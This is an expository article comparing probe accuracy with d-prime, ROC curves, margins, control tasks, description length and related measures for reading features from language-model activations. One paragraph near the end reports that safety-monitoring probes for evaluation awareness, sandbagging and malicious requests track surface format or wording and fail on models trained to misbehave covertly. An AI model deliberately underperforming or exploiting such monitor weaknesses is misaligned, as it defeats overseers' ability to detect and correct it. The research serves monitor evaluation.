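# Measuring how strongly a language model represents a feature: d-prime, ROC curves and margins compared with probe accuracy

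## Probe accuracy, d-prime, ROC curves, margins and effect sizes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to find out what information that activity carries. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words), and at each of its layers it computes a long vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. To build a probe for whether a statement is true, for instance, a researcher runs the model on statements of known truth value, stores the activations from one layer, and fits a classifier that predicts "true" or "false" from the stored vectors. The model's own weights stay as they were. Most probes are linear: they reduce the activation vector x to a single number, the probe score,

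s(x) = w · x + b

where w is a vector of weights and b a constant, both set in training. An input whose score exceeds a threshold, usually zero, goes into the positive class.

Researchers mostly grade a probe by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. Holding out examples matters more than usual for probes because activation vectors often have thousands of components, and when the components outnumber the training examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, add that the held-out examples should not be used to choose the classifier's settings either, which for a probe would include the layer.

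Probe accuracy is easily read as a measure of how strongly a model represents a feature. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) describes it as "the amount of class-discriminative information already encoded" in the activations. But *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for benchmark questions that leaked into training data, treats accuracy as meaningful only when compared with a declared control, since a capable enough probe can learn the task by itself.

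Even with good controls, probe accuracy has a ceiling, and language models reach it early in training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 published checkpoints from the early training of OLMo-2 1B, an open model, to distinguish sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from sentences like "She greeted the woman". By training step 4,000, their accuracy averaged over all 16 layers was about 95%, and it hardly changed over the next 33,000 or so steps. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports accuracies even closer to the ceiling for 164 concepts. Median accuracy was 0.653 on the untrained network, 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at the end. About nine concepts in ten scored 0.99 or above, which is too close together to rank the full set by accuracy.

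Researchers hope that the alternatives to accuracy can still distinguish between features when accuracy no longer can. In particular, they hope these measures can separate incidental features from robust ones. An incidental feature is information that happens to be readable, although the model was not trained to represent it or does not use it. A feature is robust if its classes stay separated when the wording, the dataset or the model version changes.

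### Sensitivity and the choice of threshold

Psychologists face a similar problem in measuring perception. When they ask a listener on many trials whether a faint tone was present, the proportion of correct answers depends on both how well the listener hears and how readily the listener says yes. Signal detection theory measures these separately. It grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, and David Green and John Swets set it out for psychophysics, the study of how sensation relates to physical stimuli, in an influential 1966 book.

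Signal detection theory assumes that each trial gives the observer one number, the strength of the evidence, and that the observer says yes whenever this number exceeds a criterion. Noise makes the number vary, so it has one distribution on trials with a signal and another on trials without. Sensitivity is the distance between the two distributions relative to their spread. Moving the criterion changes the observer's answers but not the sensitivity.

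Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case in which the noise distribution has mean 0, the signal distribution has mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With the criterion at 0.5, the observer says yes on 93.32% of signal trials (the hit rate, H) and on 30.85% of noise trials (the false-alarm rate, F). For a listener the evidence itself is out of reach, so the experimenter has to work backwards from these two rates:

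d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The example gives d′ = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, which is the true separation, and c = −0.5, which is a bias towards yes. With a probe, we don't have to infer the separation from the hit and false-alarm rates, because the probe score is the evidence and we can read it directly. In machine learning, the hit rate is called the true-positive rate and the false-alarm rate is called the false-positive rate. The pair of rates at the threshold in use is the probe's operating point.

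Researchers found that differing thresholds partly explained why radiologists in the 1940s disagreed about the same X-rays. Separating sensitivity from criterion also helps explain language models' errors. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. None of the models called more than 16% of the AI-written messages AI. Yet the confidence ratings of one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, ranked a random AI message above a random human one between 69% and 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. That model had useful evidence but a badly placed criterion. For GPT-5.4-mini the same figure was 20% to 34%, which means its ratings usually ranked the human message higher, and changing the criterion cannot fix that. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the distinction to models that must decide when to act,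 counting an action as a hit if the model should have acted and a false alarm if it should not have.

Where the threshold ought to lie depends on how common the positive class is and on what each kind of error costs. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best position for equal-variance normal scores. Measured in standard deviations above the mean of the negative class, it is

t = d′/2 + (1/d′) · ln [ (P(negative)/P(positive)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

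Suppose a probe has d′ = 3, positives make up one input in a hundred, and both kinds of error are equally bad. The best threshold is then t = 1.5 + 4.6/3, or about 3.03. This is just above the mean of the positive class, so the probe misses about half of the positives. Its overall accuracy is still 99.4%, compared with 99.0% for labeling every input negative. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, is therefore the better figure to convert into other measures.

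### The measures and how they convert

Write μ₁ and μ₀ for the mean probe scores of the positive and the negative class, and σ₁ and σ₀ for their standard deviations. Computed from scores, d-prime is

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √[(σ₁² + σ₀²)/2]

Cohen's d, the usual effect size for two groups, has the same numerator as d-prime. It weights the two variances by the number of examples in each class, so the two measures are equal when the classes are the same size. An effect size measures how large a difference is, while a significance test measures how strong the evidence is that a difference exists. With 5,000 examples in each class, a d of 0.2 gives a t statistic of 10, which leaves almost no doubt that the difference is real, but a classifier based on that difference is right only 54% of the time.

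These definitions require a direction along which to score activations. One simple choice is the difference-of-means direction, the vector Δ from the average activation of the negative class to that of the positive class, but it ignores that activations vary much more along some directions than others. If Σ is the average of the two classes' covariance matrices, the direction Σ⁻¹Δ gives the largest d-prime that any direction can reach on those data, √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ). Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical statistical classifier, uses this direction. The maximum d-prime is the Mahalanobis distance between the two class means, and its estimate is too high when there are many dimensions and few examples.

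The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic, a name from radar) plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It also equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. This follows from dividing the area into thin horizontal strips, one for each threshold. A strip's height is the share of positives that score exactly at the threshold, and its width is the share of negatives that score below it. Adding up height times width over all thresholds gives the probability.

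A margin belongs to a single example. With labels y = +1 and y = −1,

m(x) = y (w · x + b) / ‖w‖

is the signed distance from the decision boundary, positive when the probe classifies the example correctly. For support vector machines, a family of linear classifiers, *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) notes that the margin directly quantifies the degree of separation. Accuracy is the share of margins above zero. A margin, however, has the units of the activations, so a layer with larger activations has larger margins for that reason alone.

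Now assume that both classes have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation σ, and put the threshold halfway between the means. Each mean lies d′/2 standard deviations from the threshold, so each class has a share Φ(d′/2) on the correct side, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

balanced accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

For the AUROC, take the difference between a random positive score and a random negative score. It is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance 2σ², and the AUROC is the probability that it exceeds zero:

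AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

To allow 1% false positives, set the threshold 2.326 standard deviations above the negative mean. The positive mean then lies d′ − 2.326 standard deviations above the threshold:

true-positive rate at 1% false positives = Φ(d′ − 2.326)

The average margin fits in as well. Divided by the standard deviation of the scores along the same unit-length direction, it equals d′/2.

| d′ | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
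|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.760 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.921 | 0.372 |
| 3 | 0.933 | 0.983 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.953 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every column depends only on d′ and rises with it. Under these assumptions, all the measures therefore rank any set of probes in the same order, and replacing accuracy with d′ changes only the scale. The columns differ in where they rise fastest. Between d′ = 3 and d′ = 4, the AUROC rises by 0.015 and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives rises by 0.203, a difference that matters to anyone who can tolerate few false alarms.

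### Where the conversions fail

d-prime can add information to accuracy only where one of the assumptions breaks, or where accuracy sits so near its ceiling that a finite test cannot resolve the differences.

A misplaced threshold is the clearest case of accuracy falling with no change in the activations. If the threshold of a probe with d′ = 2 is lowered to the mean of the negative class, the probe accepts 98% of positives and half of all negatives, and balanced accuracy drops from 84% to 74%. d-prime stays the same, but so does the AUROC, so this is more an argument against accuracy at a fixed threshold than an argument for d-prime. Accuracy at a fixed threshold still matters for a deployed monitor, because its threshold is fixed and 74% is the performance its users get.

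If the two classes have unequal variances, the AUROC formula still holds exactly for normal scores, because the definition above averages the variances. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) presents the same average-variance quantity, under the name d_a, for the case in which signal scores spread more widely than noise scores. The other conversions no longer hold. Suppose d′ = 3 and the classes have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.32, which keeps the average variance at 1. The AUROC is 0.983 whichever class is wider. But at 1% false positives, the probe catches 92% of positives if the negatives are the narrow class and 44% if they are the wide class. Howard and colleagues warn that two classifiers with the same area can differ at the threshold that matters. The ROC curve shows this difference, while d-prime and the AUROC do not. The two standard deviations also show it and are easy to report.

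The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while d-prime depends on their values, so a few extreme scores can distort d-prime badly. Suppose d′ is 6, both classes have a standard deviation of 1, and one positive example in a hundred moves another 100 units away from the boundary, in the correct direction. No example has become harder to classify, and the AUROC does not change. But the variance of the positive class rises from 1 to about 100, and d′ falls from 6 to about 1. For the same reason, converting the scores to probabilities with a squashing function changes d-prime but not the AUROC. D-prime is hard to interpret without a histogram showing the shape of the score distributions.

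### Six against ten

The case for d-prime is strongest when accuracy is near 100%. Suppose two probes for different features have d-primes of 6 and 10, and each is tested on 500 items, half of them positive. The conversion formula gives an expected 0.7 errors for d′ = 6 and about 0.0001 for d′ = 10. Both probes score about 100%, and the weaker one makes no errors in roughly half of such tests.

If noise triples the standard deviation of the scores for both features and leaves the means unchanged, the d-primes fall to 2 and 3.33, and accuracy falls to about 84% and 95%. The first probe now makes 79 errors and the second makes 24, although their accuracy on the clean test was indistinguishable. We could have predicted this difference from their d-primes on the clean data.

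The prediction works because the example disturbs both features by the same relative amount. Real disturbances may not be equal in this way. If the separation of the feature with d′ = 10 comes from a few words that happen to mark one class in the test set, a change of vocabulary may destroy it and leave the feature with d′ = 6 unaffected. No conversion formula can establish whether separation on familiar data predicts separation on unfamiliar data, so this has to be tested.

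Reblitz-Richardson ran an experiment of this general kind, adding random noise to the activations at levels of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 and recording the "critical noise", the level at which a probe's accuracy falls below 60%. This measure behaves more like a margin than like d-prime. For normal scores and a threshold midway between the class means, 60% accuracy corresponds to d′ = 0.51. The noise needed to reduce a probe's accuracy to 60% is about twice the raw distance between the class means, almost regardless of the classes' original spread. Two features whose class means are 1 unit apart, with spreads of 0.1 and 0.5, have d-primes of 10 and 2, but their critical noise levels would be 1.97 and 1.91.

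So the measure has the same problem with units as the margin, as Reblitz-Richardson found. Before rescaling, the late layers of OLMo-2 1B tolerated some 7 to 15 times as much noise as the early ones. But typical activation size also grew about eightfold from early to late layers, and after rescaling the ratio shrank to about 2. Rescaling also removed much of the apparent change over training after accuracy had levelled off. The same caution applies to the probe margins in *Calibrated concept profiles*, whose median rose from 13.8 early in training to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8 while accuracy stayed flat. A raw margin can grow because separation has improved or merely because activations are larger, and dividing by the spread distinguishes the two.

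Reblitz-Richardson's comparisons within a single layer avoid the problem as long as the layer's scale does not change. Peak probe accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 after fine-tuning on each of three bodies of text, while average critical noise was 5.63 after training on bare moral statements ("Stealing is wrong"), 6.94 after moral stories and 7.38 after unrelated text. The differences in noise are suggestive, though the averages are based on a grid of five widely spaced noise levels. They are also odd if the theory is that accuracy hits a ceiling, because 75% is far below a ceiling. If the scores were normal with equal variances, equal accuracy at this level would mean equal d-prime, and the difference in noise tolerance would have to come from raw distances and spreads that grew together.

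### A test without errors

There are two ways to compute d-prime, and they give different results when probe accuracy is near 100%. The formula based on hit and false-alarm rates gives an infinite d-prime when a probe makes no errors, because a hit rate of 1 corresponds to a z of plus infinity and a false-alarm rate of 0 to a z of minus infinity. This is a routine problem for probes at 100% accuracy, which are the ones people want d-prime for.

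The standard correction, which Stanislaw and Todorov call loglinear, adds half a hit and half a false alarm to the counts and one trial to each class. Its advocates apply it to every dataset, whether or not any errors occurred. For a perfect score on 250 positives and 250 negatives, it gives H = 250.5/251 and F = 0.5/251, so d′ = 5.76. Every probe with a perfect score on that test gets this value, whether its true d′ is 6 or 10. When a probe makes no errors, its corrected d′ depends only on the size of the test set, rising from 4.67 with 50 items per class to 7.08 with 2,500.

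Computing d-prime from the means and variances of the scores avoids these problems. The result is finite, every item contributes, and 500 items are enough to distinguish a d′ of 6 from a d′ of 10, since for normal scores the standard error is about 0.2 at d′ = 6 and 0.3 at d′ = 10. But inferring an error rate from d′ requires assuming that the scores stay normal far into the tails. The most extreme of 250 draws from a normal distribution is seldom much more than three standard deviations from the mean, while a d′ of 10 puts the threshold five standard deviations out and implies one error in about 3.5 million items. So d′ is a sound description of the bulk of the scores, but the error rate it implies is extrapolated along a normal curve that nobody has checked that far out.

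The AUROC doesn't avoid this problem. Howard and colleagues recommend estimating a metric's uncertainty with the bootstrap when data are scarce, which means resampling the test set many times with replacement. But if every positive outscores every negative in the test set, the same is true in every resample, so the AUROC is always exactly 1 and its estimated uncertainty is zero.

### Four meanings of "strong"

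When people say that a model represents a feature strongly, they may mean that a probe can detect it on held-out data, that examples lie far from the probe's decision boundary, that the classes remain separated when the data changes, or that the model uses the feature. Strong evidence for one of these claims can leave the others unsettled.

Held-out accuracy and AUROC are adequate measures of readability, but high scores are easy to reach. In Laubrock's study of six open-weight models, probes separated AI-written from human-written German texts well, but so did simple classifiers that used only which words and word sequences occurred. If those are enough to separate the texts, it is not very surprising that a probe can also do it from the activations of a model that has processed them.

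Margins and d-prime both measure distance from the boundary, margins in the units of the activations and d-prime in standard deviations. This distance depends on both the probe and the dataset.

Measuring a probe's stability under distribution shift (a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is used on) requires a second dataset. A shift can bring the means closer together, widen the spread, or move both classes in the same direction. In the last case, d-prime and the AUROC don't change, but accuracy can fall. If both means of a d′ = 6 probe move up by three standard deviations, half of the negatives land above the threshold and balanced accuracy drops to 75%. A probe with d′ = 10 would still score 99% after the same move, so a larger d-prime gives some protection, though none against a shift that reverses the direction. After Laubrock fine-tuned a model on 2,000 labelled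 judgments of news texts, its answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were reversed on chat messages, where they followed the scores of a probe trained on news. Reblitz-Richardson built a dataset for testing probes under distribution shift. Its sentence pairs keep the action and change a mild word ("She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother" against "to humiliate"). The probe is trained on three types of construction and tested on a fourth that shares almost no contrasting words with them.

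Whether a model uses a feature is a separate question from whether the feature can be read out, and neuroscientists distinguished the two early on. Landy describes how William Newsome and colleagues recorded single neurons in monkeys that were judging the direction of moving dots. ROC analysis showed how much information a neuron's firing carried about the motion, and a separate analysis showed how much it carried about the decision the monkey was about to make. *Two Speeds of Learning* points out that in artificial networks, probe accuracy measures whether structure is linearly accessible, regardless of whether the rest of the network uses it. In Laubrock's results on negated statements, probes decoded the truth of the statements at or near ceiling in every model, base or post-trained, but several base models gave answers that did not use it. Post-training corrected those answers.

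## Random labels and untrained networks: when high accuracy means little

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers using probes to study grammar in language models noticed that a probe could often learn random labels, and could often learn real ones from a network with random weights. Neither should happen if accuracy measured what a model has learned. These objections to probe accuracy don't depend on the size of the model. Most of the experiments used ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads a sentence one word at a time and is tiny by current standards, but a closely related problem arose in a 2026 experiment on a much larger model.

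### Labels that a probe can only memorize

A popular test for probes was part-of-speech tagging. The probe receives the model's vector for one word in a sentence and chooses one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much the probe itself contributed to a high score on this test. They gave each distinct word a random tag, drawing each tag about as often as it occurs in real text, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. If "dog" drew "adverb", it was labeled an adverb in every sentence, in both the training and test data.

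No knowledge of grammar helps with such labels. To get them right on new sentences, the probe has to recognize the word from its vector and recall which tag went with it in training. The best possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus a few lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as

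selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

They compared linear probes with multilayer ones, which first compute a set of intermediate values (hidden units) from the vector and then classify those.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
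| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by about 12 on the random ones. Dropout, the usual way to regularize a probe at the time, did not produce a similar gap between real and random tags.

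The large probe also often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the linear probe seldom did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the large probe picked up separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" and combined them itself. A forum post, *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability*, points out that the more expressive the probe, the more a positive result is evidence about the probe rather than the model. Its example is Othello-GPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers at first needed nonlinear probes to recover whether each square was empty, black or white. Neel Nanda then found that linear probes were enough if the labels were "empty", "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player to move. The nonlinear probes had been converting the model's categories into the researchers'.

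Selectivity also distinguished representations that accuracy could not. Hewitt and Liang built an untrained comparison network that kept ELMo's trained word vectors but combined them using random weights. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so training seems to have added almost nothing by that measure. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. The likely explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the untrained network and is a good guide to part of speech.

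There is some doubt about what control accuracy measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that a plain lookup table, with no learned parameters, solves a control task about as well as anything can. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control accuracy doesn't depend on the probe alone, because it fell substantially when the probes were applied to a random model. Hewitt and Liang's results support this objection. The same kind of linear probe scored 75.7% on random tags in the untrained network, 71.2% in ELMo's first layer and 65.2% in its second. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe's capacity to memorize and how easily it can identify words from the activations. It seems safer to treat selectivity as a check on one shortcut, recognizing the word, than as a measure of how strongly a model represents grammar.

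Selectivity is also compressed near 100%, because it is a difference between two accuracies. A selectivity of 4 points can come from accuracies of 99% and 95%, or of 74% and 70%. For a two-class probe with normal scores, the first pair corresponds to d-primes of 4.7 and 3.3, and the second to 1.3 and 1.0. Subtracting d-primes instead of accuracies would distinguish these cases.

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes. But the kind of random label matters a great deal. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) describes probes that sort retrieved evidence into three states, with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91 on 13 models. When the researchers shuffled the labels across individual examples, accuracy averaged 0.332, almost exactly chance. This test is easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's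 because when every example has its own random label, nothing a probe learns in training carries over to held-out examples. Even a probe that can memorize a great deal will score at chance. The test can detect a leak between training and test data, but not that a probe is memorizing words.

The design of the dataset can also rule out memorization. In some of the tasks in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), no word sequence in the test set occurs in the training set, so memorizing sequences does not help. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count characters, omits control tasks on the grounds that its labels do not allow this kind of memorization.

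### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead proposed a measure that includes the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. A label gets a worse score if a probe needs a great many examples or a large set of weights to learn it.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 0 bits if p is 100%, 1 bit if p is 50%, and 6.6 bits if p is 1%. But Bob has no trained probe at the start, so the total must also include the bits needed to get one to him.

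The online code does this indirectly. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, at log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, each. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to compress the labels up to the 0.2% mark. They retrain on everything sent so far, she goes on to 0.4%, and so on until Bob has the full set. With K possible labels, t₁ labels in the first block and S blocks in all, the description length is

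L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(block i+1 | probe trained on blocks 1 to i), for i = 1 to S − 1

If a probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, most of the labels take few bits to encode. Random tags take many bits because the probe can't predict the tag of a new word. Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, with more bits for weights that need to be precise. The two codes gave mostly similar results.

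They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending all the training labels uncompressed would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, without context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
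| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

On the bare word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags took 1.75 times as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the random tags never had the shorter description length. Description length also varied less across random seeds. Whether the first or second layer had the higher accuracy depended on the seed, while their description lengths stayed well apart.

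The measure also distinguished trained from untrained networks fairly well. For part-of-speech tags in a second dataset, first-layer accuracy was 97.8% in the trained ELMo and 95.7% in a version with random weights above the word vectors, while the online code was 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one. In at least one exception, a task about whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the second layer's variational code was slightly longer for the trained network (56.8 kilobits) than for the random one (54.3), although the trained network had higher accuracy.

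D-prime describes the scores of a finished probe, while much of a description length can come from the period when the probe was still learning. Take the earlier example of two features with d-primes of 6 and 10, tested on 500 items. If the finished probes give well-calibrated probabilities, encoding the 500 labels takes about 3 bits at d′ = 6 and less than a thousandth of a bit at d′ = 10, compared with 500 bits uncompressed. Description length can therefore distinguish features this easy only by how many examples the probe needed to learn each one.

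### What an untrained network already carries

A probe can find information even in a network with random weights, because those weights still compute a fixed function of the input. Inputs that differ therefore usually produce different activations. If two classes of input differ in some simple way, part of that difference often remains in the activations, and a probe can use it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead fish. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomized. A probe trained on the activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted whether they were positive or negative better than chance. The paper recommends testing a probe against a randomized copy of the same network instead of against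 chance. This comparison removed some false discoveries and made effect sizes much smaller. It is also useful for d-prime, because a d′ of 2 in a trained model is much less impressive if the untrained model gives 1.8.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, provide the clearest experimental case of an incidental feature, because they controlled which feature the network needed for its task. They generated images that each showed one shape with one texture in one color. The training images included seven shapes, seven textures and seven colors, with no correlation between the three features. They then trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, two older image-recognition networks, to classify the images by one of the features, and used linear probes to look for all three.

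Before training, probes could read all three features above the chance level of 14.3%, color most easily and texture least. In a similar dataset, where a large letter consisted of many copies of a small one, probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified each letter more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% for chance. Training made the feature that the network had to classify easier to read, unless probe accuracy was already at its maximum. It made the other features harder to read, though they remained above chance.

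Training the network to recognize shapes removed only part of the texture information it had at the start, even though texture didn't help with the task. A researcher who probed only the trained network and compared the result with chance could easily conclude that it had learned to represent texture.

Training could make a feature less readable even when the feature was useful for the task. When shape and color both predicted the correct answer perfectly, color was almost perfectly readable after training, but shape was less readable in some layers than before. In a smaller experiment with binary inputs, Hermann and Lampinen made a difficult feature agree with the label 90% of the time and varied how often an easy one did. The network favored the easy feature even when that feature agreed with the label only 80% of the time.

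Hermann and Lampinen measured accuracy. For the suppressed features, d-prime would probably have added little, because accuracy was below its ceiling and already distinguished them from the trained features. For color, however, probes were already perfectly accurate on the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet, so accuracy there could not rise when the network learned to classify by color. Only a measure such as d-prime or the margin could show whether training moved the colors further apart.

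However, a feature with a weak signal may still be one the network was trained to report. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that was trained to report two features, one easy and one hard, and did so perfectly on held-out inputs. In its last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. For a two-class feature with equal class sizes, this variance is a quarter of the squared distance between the class means, so a tenfold difference in variance means that the easy feature's class means are about three times as far apart. Ranking the features by raw margin would make the hard one look incidental, even though the network was trained to report it. D-prime is less prone to this error because it divides the distance between the class means by the spread within the classes.

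### A perfect probe for the wrong thing

The signals in all of these cases are weak or hard to learn, but a confound can be strong and easy to learn. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B, an open model, to recognize deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). They used 250 questions for each kind of reasoning, drawn from a different benchmark for each. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe classified the questions with 100% accuracy.

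However, the deductive questions all came from one benchmark, the inductive questions from a second, and the abductive questions from a third. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary and subject matter, and one offers two answer options while the others offer four. A probe that detected only which benchmark a question came from would also score 100%.

Most of the measures discussed so far would have missed this, because the classes really were far apart and the mistake would have been in what the difference was called. Sahoo and colleagues ran a permutation test, which compares the probe with probes trained on shuffled labels, and the result was highly significant (p < 0.0002). They also divided the distance between the centers of each pair of classes by the classes' average radius. This ratio is related to d-prime but counts spread in all directions, and it exceeded 1 for every pair. If the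 spread were equal over 25 dimensions, a ratio of 1 would correspond to a d′ of 5 along the line between the centers. Description length would presumably have been short as well, since a probe needs few examples to tell three such different benchmarks apart.

To remove the confound, Sahoo and colleagues used a regression to predict the activations from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. Accuracy on what remained was about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation, but their method almost guarantees a drop to chance. Because the benchmark and the kind of reasoning are the same variable here, subtracting what the benchmark predicts makes the class means nearly equal. That would bring d-prime close to zero in every direction even if the model represented deduction strongly. Sahoo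 and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove real signal, and they leave a version without the benchmark variable to future work. Format is still the simpler explanation of the 100% accuracy, but no measure can separate format from reasoning on this dataset.

A better control keeps the suspected confound and randomizes everything else. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to success when researchers patch them into another run. Early activations succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognizing position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, so that a control probe trained on them could exploit position but nothing else. All 50 real probes tested this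 way had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

Applying this control to the reasoning benchmarks would have exposed the problem. All questions in a benchmark have the same label, so shuffling the labels within it changes nothing. The control probe would also score 100%, so selectivity would be zero.

Probes meant for safety monitoring face the same risk. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that evaluation-awareness probes, which are supposed to show whether a model can tell that it is being tested, may respond mainly to the format of benchmarks. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, AUROC for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) was 0.89 on ordinary test data but 0.51 on models trained to misbehave without mentioning it in their output. *The Illusion of Intent* describes probes for malicious requests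 whose AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. Their perfect separation of the original prompts did not predict this result, which means that the ranking was mostly reversed (for normal scores, a d′ below −1.8).

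## Brain-scan decoding: replacing accuracy with cross-validated distance

Neuroscientists had a similar problem with accuracy when they decoded brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygenation in voxels, small cubes of brain tissue. A region's voxel responses to one stimulus form a vector, much like a language model's activations. A linear classifier can learn to tell from such vectors whether a person was looking at a face or a chair.

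Many researchers also wanted to know how different two responses were. In representational similarity analysis, they fill a table with the dissimilarities between a brain region's responses to every pair of stimuli, then compare it with tables from other people, other regions or computer models. Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2021) point out in *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization* that a classic study with 92 images needed 4,186 of these values. Researchers often used a classifier's accuracy on each pair as the value. This treats accuracy as a distance, as does ranking features by probe accuracy.

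### Two halves of the same recording

*Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (Walther et al., 2016) tests how well accuracy works as a distance by comparing it with Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance and correlation distance (1 minus the correlation between two patterns) on four fMRI datasets and in simulations. *Estimating representational dissimilarity measures* (Walther, 2014) describes the main test, which splits the recordings in half, computes the full table of dissimilarities from each half, and correlates the two tables. The true dissimilarities should be the same in both halves, so a low correlation suggests that a measure has mostly picked up noise.

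The continuous distances were substantially more reliable than accuracy. Walther and colleagues attribute part of the gap to discretization. Suppose a scan has four runs, each yielding one pattern per stimulus, and a classifier trains on three runs and is tested on the fourth, rotating through all four. A pair of stimuli then has eight test patterns, so accuracy can take only nine values. If the classifier gets all eight right, the pair scores 100% whether the stimuli are barely separated or far apart. Probes usually have larger test sets, but the same problem occurs near 100%. With 500 test items, only six of the 501 possible accuracies are 99% or higher.

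All the patterns can also shift together between runs. The threshold learned in training can then be in the wrong place, as can happen with a probe under distribution shift. A distance subtracts one pattern from the other within the same run, so the shared shift cancels.

### Building a distance with a true zero

Walther and colleagues recommended the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam, 2016) explains how to compute it.

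The calculation starts by whitening the noise, because some voxels are noisier than others and neighboring voxels tend to share noise. Researchers estimate the noise covariance matrix Σ from the part of the signal that the stimuli do not explain, then multiply each pattern by Σ^(−1/2). If the estimate is good, the noise then has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Because Σ is hard to estimate with many voxels, researchers usually shrink the estimate toward a diagonal matrix. This keeps each voxel's own variance and reduces the covariances between voxels.

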